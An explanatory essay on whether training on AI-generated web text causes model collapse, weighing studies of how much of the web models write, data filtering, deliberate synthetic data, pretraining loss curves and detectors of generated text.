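The main public source of web text is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that it holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion each month. Old captures stay available, so the archive resembles the accumulating pool in the theory. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the leading developers already hold copies of the web made before chatbots.

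Training sets have also grown. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. Larger training sets slow random drift even under replacement, but the supply of text limits their growth. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an estimate of a quadrillion tokens for all available text, which is about six doublings from Llama 3.

Developers also start each new pretraining run from random parameters, at least for the leading models that Schaeffer and colleagues list. Errors can then pass from one model to the next only through the data, whereas they could also pass through the parameters in the experiments where researchers continued training the previous model.

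There have been few rounds of training on model-generated data so far. OpenAI has published measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Even if each had learned from the one before, that would make only 12 rounds. The real number is probably lower, because text must be published, crawled and selected before a later model can learn from it, and some of these models came out only months apart.

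Schaeffer and colleagues use a model of word frequencies to estimate how long total collapse would take under replacement. In their formula, the expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of tokens times the entropy of the original distribution, and they conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. The formula is right for two possible outcomes but overestimates the time when there are many. Tracing the tokens' descent backwards shows that all n tokens come from a single original token after about 2n rounds on average, however large the vocabulary. For a quadrillion tokens that is still two quadrillion rounds, so the conclusion about total collapse holds. But we can infer little from it about rare phrases, because their effective sample size may be three.

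### How much of the web do models write?

The theory also depends on how much human data keeps arriving. In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing, but many pages in it were too old for a chatbot to have written them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35 percent.

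The detector, Open Pangram, is itself a language model that scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated). Pew Research Center counted every page that scored at least 0.2, so its count includes human drafts that a chatbot revised. The detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those flags must be mistakes. It agreed with the same company's commercial detector on 96 percent of pages, but that figure overstates its reliability because both detectors classify most pages as human. If the two detectors flagged similar shares of pages, the published agreement statistics imply that each flagged about 5 percent and that the other did not flag more than a third of those. False positives and missed pages partly cancel in the overall share, so it is much more reliable than a verdict on a single page.

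The 35 percent figure is also less reliable because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and those pages aren't a random sample of the web.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages in many languages and corrects for the false positives and false negatives of AI-text detectors. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites instead and found that models had written most of the prose on about a fifth of them.

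| Study | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with signs of AI writing or editing | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, among pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% |
| He and Govindan | English sites whose prose is mostly machine-written | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |

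It isn't clear why the estimates for all pages differ so much. Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew for reporting raw detector flags, but if the detector falsely flags 1 percent of human pages, correcting for its errors would raise Pew's 10 percent to 24 percent only if it also missed about 60 percent of AI text. Language can't explain the gap either, since Visokay and colleagues find more AI text on English pages than on others. Their exclusion of very short pages may account for some of it.

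In the theory, the makeup of new text matters more than the makeup of all text. A fitted mean in a growing pool improves at the normal rate if at least slightly more than half of each new batch is real. Pew's 35 percent would meet this condition, but the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured makes this less certain. Since January 2025 the share of pages with AI text has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. At that rate, it was about 16 percent in August 2025. If a fifth of the pages in the latest crawl were less than a year old, and older pages stayed the same, about 56 percent of the new pages would have to contain AI text. If two fifths were new, 36 percent would.

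These percentages overstate the generated share as defined in the theory, because an edited page can still contain facts that only its human author knew. They also don't measure how many rounds of retraining preceded a text.

### Why a share of pages isn't a share of training data

Developers select their training data rather than sampling the web at random. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* notes that they usually filter Common Crawl, which is full of duplicates and unwanted material, and combine it with other sources such as books, medical papers and code. They can also repeat some sources and skip others. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, including much of social media.

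Generated text is unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by centrality, meaning how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and on 27.5 percent in the least central group, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Pew found AI text on about 10 percent of .com pages but only about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who favours central or institutional sites will therefore collect less of it.

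Ordinary quality filters may not help much. He and Govindan found that a fifth of sites were machine-written even after they kept only pages that passed a filter designed for language-model training data. The filter rejects repetitive text and pages with too few common English words, so it checks for ordinary prose, which chatbots produce easily. Such rules could even remove unusual human writing while letting fluent generated text through.

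Filtering seems to have helped average performance. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, newer data cut the computing power needed for the same benchmark scores to a twelfth, and newer recipes cut it to a little over a quarter. The newer datasets are larger and better filtered, and any harm from generated text in them was smaller than the gains from those improvements. But the benchmarks were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, so the loss of rare content would hardly affect the scores.

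Patel and Han also suspect that data quality matters less for large models because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering leaves less data, so a developer has to repeat it more often, and too much repetition hurts performance. The largest models may therefore be trained on less strictly filtered web text than the small ones in this experiment.

### Text that developers generate on purpose

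Developers also add generated text deliberately. Patel and Han describe this as widespread, though they did not test what it does to a model. Three technical reports from 2025 show different ways of doing it:

- Moonshot AI's report on its Kimi K2 model describes rewriting factual text in different styles, so that the model meets the same knowledge in new words instead of repeating a document.
- DeepSeek's report on its R1 model describes reinforcement learning in which programs check mathematical answers and run code against tests. Selected outputs from R1 then served as training examples for smaller models.
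- Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models describes trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code written by earlier Qwen models, some of them specialists in mathematics or programming.

These methods differ in how much outside information they bring in. A rewritten document takes its facts from a real one. If the source mentions an obscure village, a faithful rewrite mentions it too, even if the model would rarely do so on its own. But the wording comes from the model, so rewriting can preserve rare facts while losing rare ways of expressing them.

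A program that checks answers adds information about which ones are right, as in the theory of verification, but the amount is small. If a tenth of the answers are correct, each verdict carries 0.47 bits on average, so 10,000 verdicts carry less than 600 bytes. This information can still be very valuable, because it corrects mistakes that the model would otherwise repeat. But the checker doesn't preserve variety among correct answers. If a model solves a problem by one valid method nine times out of ten and by another the rest of the time, the program accepts both, so it doesn't stop the less common method from gradually disappearing.

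A weaker model trained on a stronger model's output gains information from data it never saw. It also picks up the stronger model's errors, and training on more of the same output won't remove them. Because the weaker model gets information from outside, it isn't in a closed loop, but the two models would form one if they kept training on each other's output without fresh data.

Textbooks that a model writes from its own knowledge come closest to the closed loop in the theory. But the developer's choice of topics and any real sources in the prompts still add outside information, and much of the rest of the training set is real text.

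Unplanned generated text on the web is a mixture of all these cases. A person's report on a local flood adds new facts to the web even if a chatbot tidied it up, but a site full of unedited chatbot articles adds hardly any.

### Can rare content disappear while the average improves?

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without bound, because real and generated data accumulate while datasets get larger and better. The theory of accumulation mostly supports them, at least for random errors. But they accept the main objection to their optimism, which is that a model can improve on average while getting worse on rare content. They expect models to lose some of this content, though they consider how much and how fast unknown, and they warn that the harm may fall mostly on small or disadvantaged groups.

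*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) provides evidence about the average by reporting the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate this loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a test text, so lower is better.

The test text was a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the models had not trained on. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and 17 percent in the second. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities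 for pacing the frontier*, published a curve showing that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen.

These curves show no catastrophic rise in average error. But they can't rule out that generated data did some harm, because computing power, training methods and data all changed at the same time. A model trained without any generated text might have done better or worse, and nobody has published that comparison for a leading model.

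The sudden acceleration is open to several explanations:

- gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI solved earlier problems with scaling up pretraining and then applied two years of research at once.
- Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, so it would affect the earlier part of the curve more than the drop in 2026.
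- The same blog post notes that the test set is small and that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, although its author doubts this.

None of these explanations requires generated data to have helped or hurt.

An average can also hide a large loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand belongs to rare content, and that the probability a model gives to those tokens falls a thousandfold. The model has then practically forgotten the material, but its average loss rises by only

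ln(1000) / 1000 ≈ 0.007.

At the pace of 2026, ordinary progress on the other tokens would cancel this out in about 16 days.

The choice of test text weakens the evidence further. A company's code contains few minority dialects or obscure historical facts, so a model could forget both without any change in its loss. If earlier models wrote some of the code, later models might even get a lower loss because they had picked up the same habits. The loss is also measured before developers train the model to be a chatbot, so it misses any variety lost in that training.

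A better test would measure the loss separately for common and rare material, on human text from before 2022 that no model had trained on. Schaeffer and colleagues call the error on rare material alone "tail risk", which neither company's published curve measures.

Pew found that em dashes on web pages published after ChatGPT's release rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in 2026. Words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled in frequency. One round of generation is enough to explain this. If a third of the recent pages are AI-written and human authors kept to the 2023 rate, an average of about 22 em dashes per 10,000 words on the AI pages would produce the 2026 figure. Later models will learn from this mix of human and AI text, but the change doesn't show that repeated retraining has made models' output less varied.

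### Finding and removing generated text

A developer who could identify generated text could remove it or give it less weight. According to the theory for a fitted mean, the gain would be modest unless most new text is generated.

Real detectors are far from perfect, and even a low error rate matters when most text is human-written. He and Govindan consider a web where models write 5 percent of sites. If a detector caught all of those sites but also flagged 1 percent of human-written sites, about one in six flagged sites would be human-written. They reduce such errors by combining scores from 15 pages per site. In tests, their method wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of human-written sites and missed about 2 percent of machine-written sites.

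One of the wrongly flagged sites hosts the Bible. The detector flags text that language models can easily predict, and the Bible is easy to predict because it often appears in their training data. Missed model-generated text is a more serious problem for the future, since cheap open detectors fail to recognise text from the newest models. He and Govindan therefore treat their figure of 20.9 percent as a lower bound. A proprietary detector could do better, but would cost over 300 times as much.

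*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to assess a whole collection of text before anyone trains on it. The method measures the variety of words, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much several small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. Generated text should have less variety, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement. The method then calculates how far these measurements are from those of text known to be written by humans.

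Myakala and colleagues' tests were tiny. In one, they built collections of text by mixing clean sentences with repetitive templates they had written by hand. The combined score ranked the collections well by their share of templates, but word variety alone did slightly better. That is unsurprising, because repetitive templates are easy to spot. Fluent text from a current chatbot is much harder to spot, and they did not test text from leading models or from repeated retraining.

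The method's false alarm rate also depended on how the alarm threshold was set. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5 percent of clean texts, the method flagged 21 percent of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic texts. A threshold set on a separate sample reduced this to about 4 percent. Most of these test texts came from templates too, so the error rates on real contracts or medical notes could be different.

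Their last experiment shows that aggressive cleaning can keep a model from learning some facts. They hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70 percent generated text, removed the most suspicious parts, and trained a small model on the rest. The generated text had done no measurable harm, so removing it brought no improvement. When they removed three quarters of the collection, they also removed some of the documents containing the facts. In the version with handwritten templates, the model's recall of the facts fell from 100 to 75 percent.
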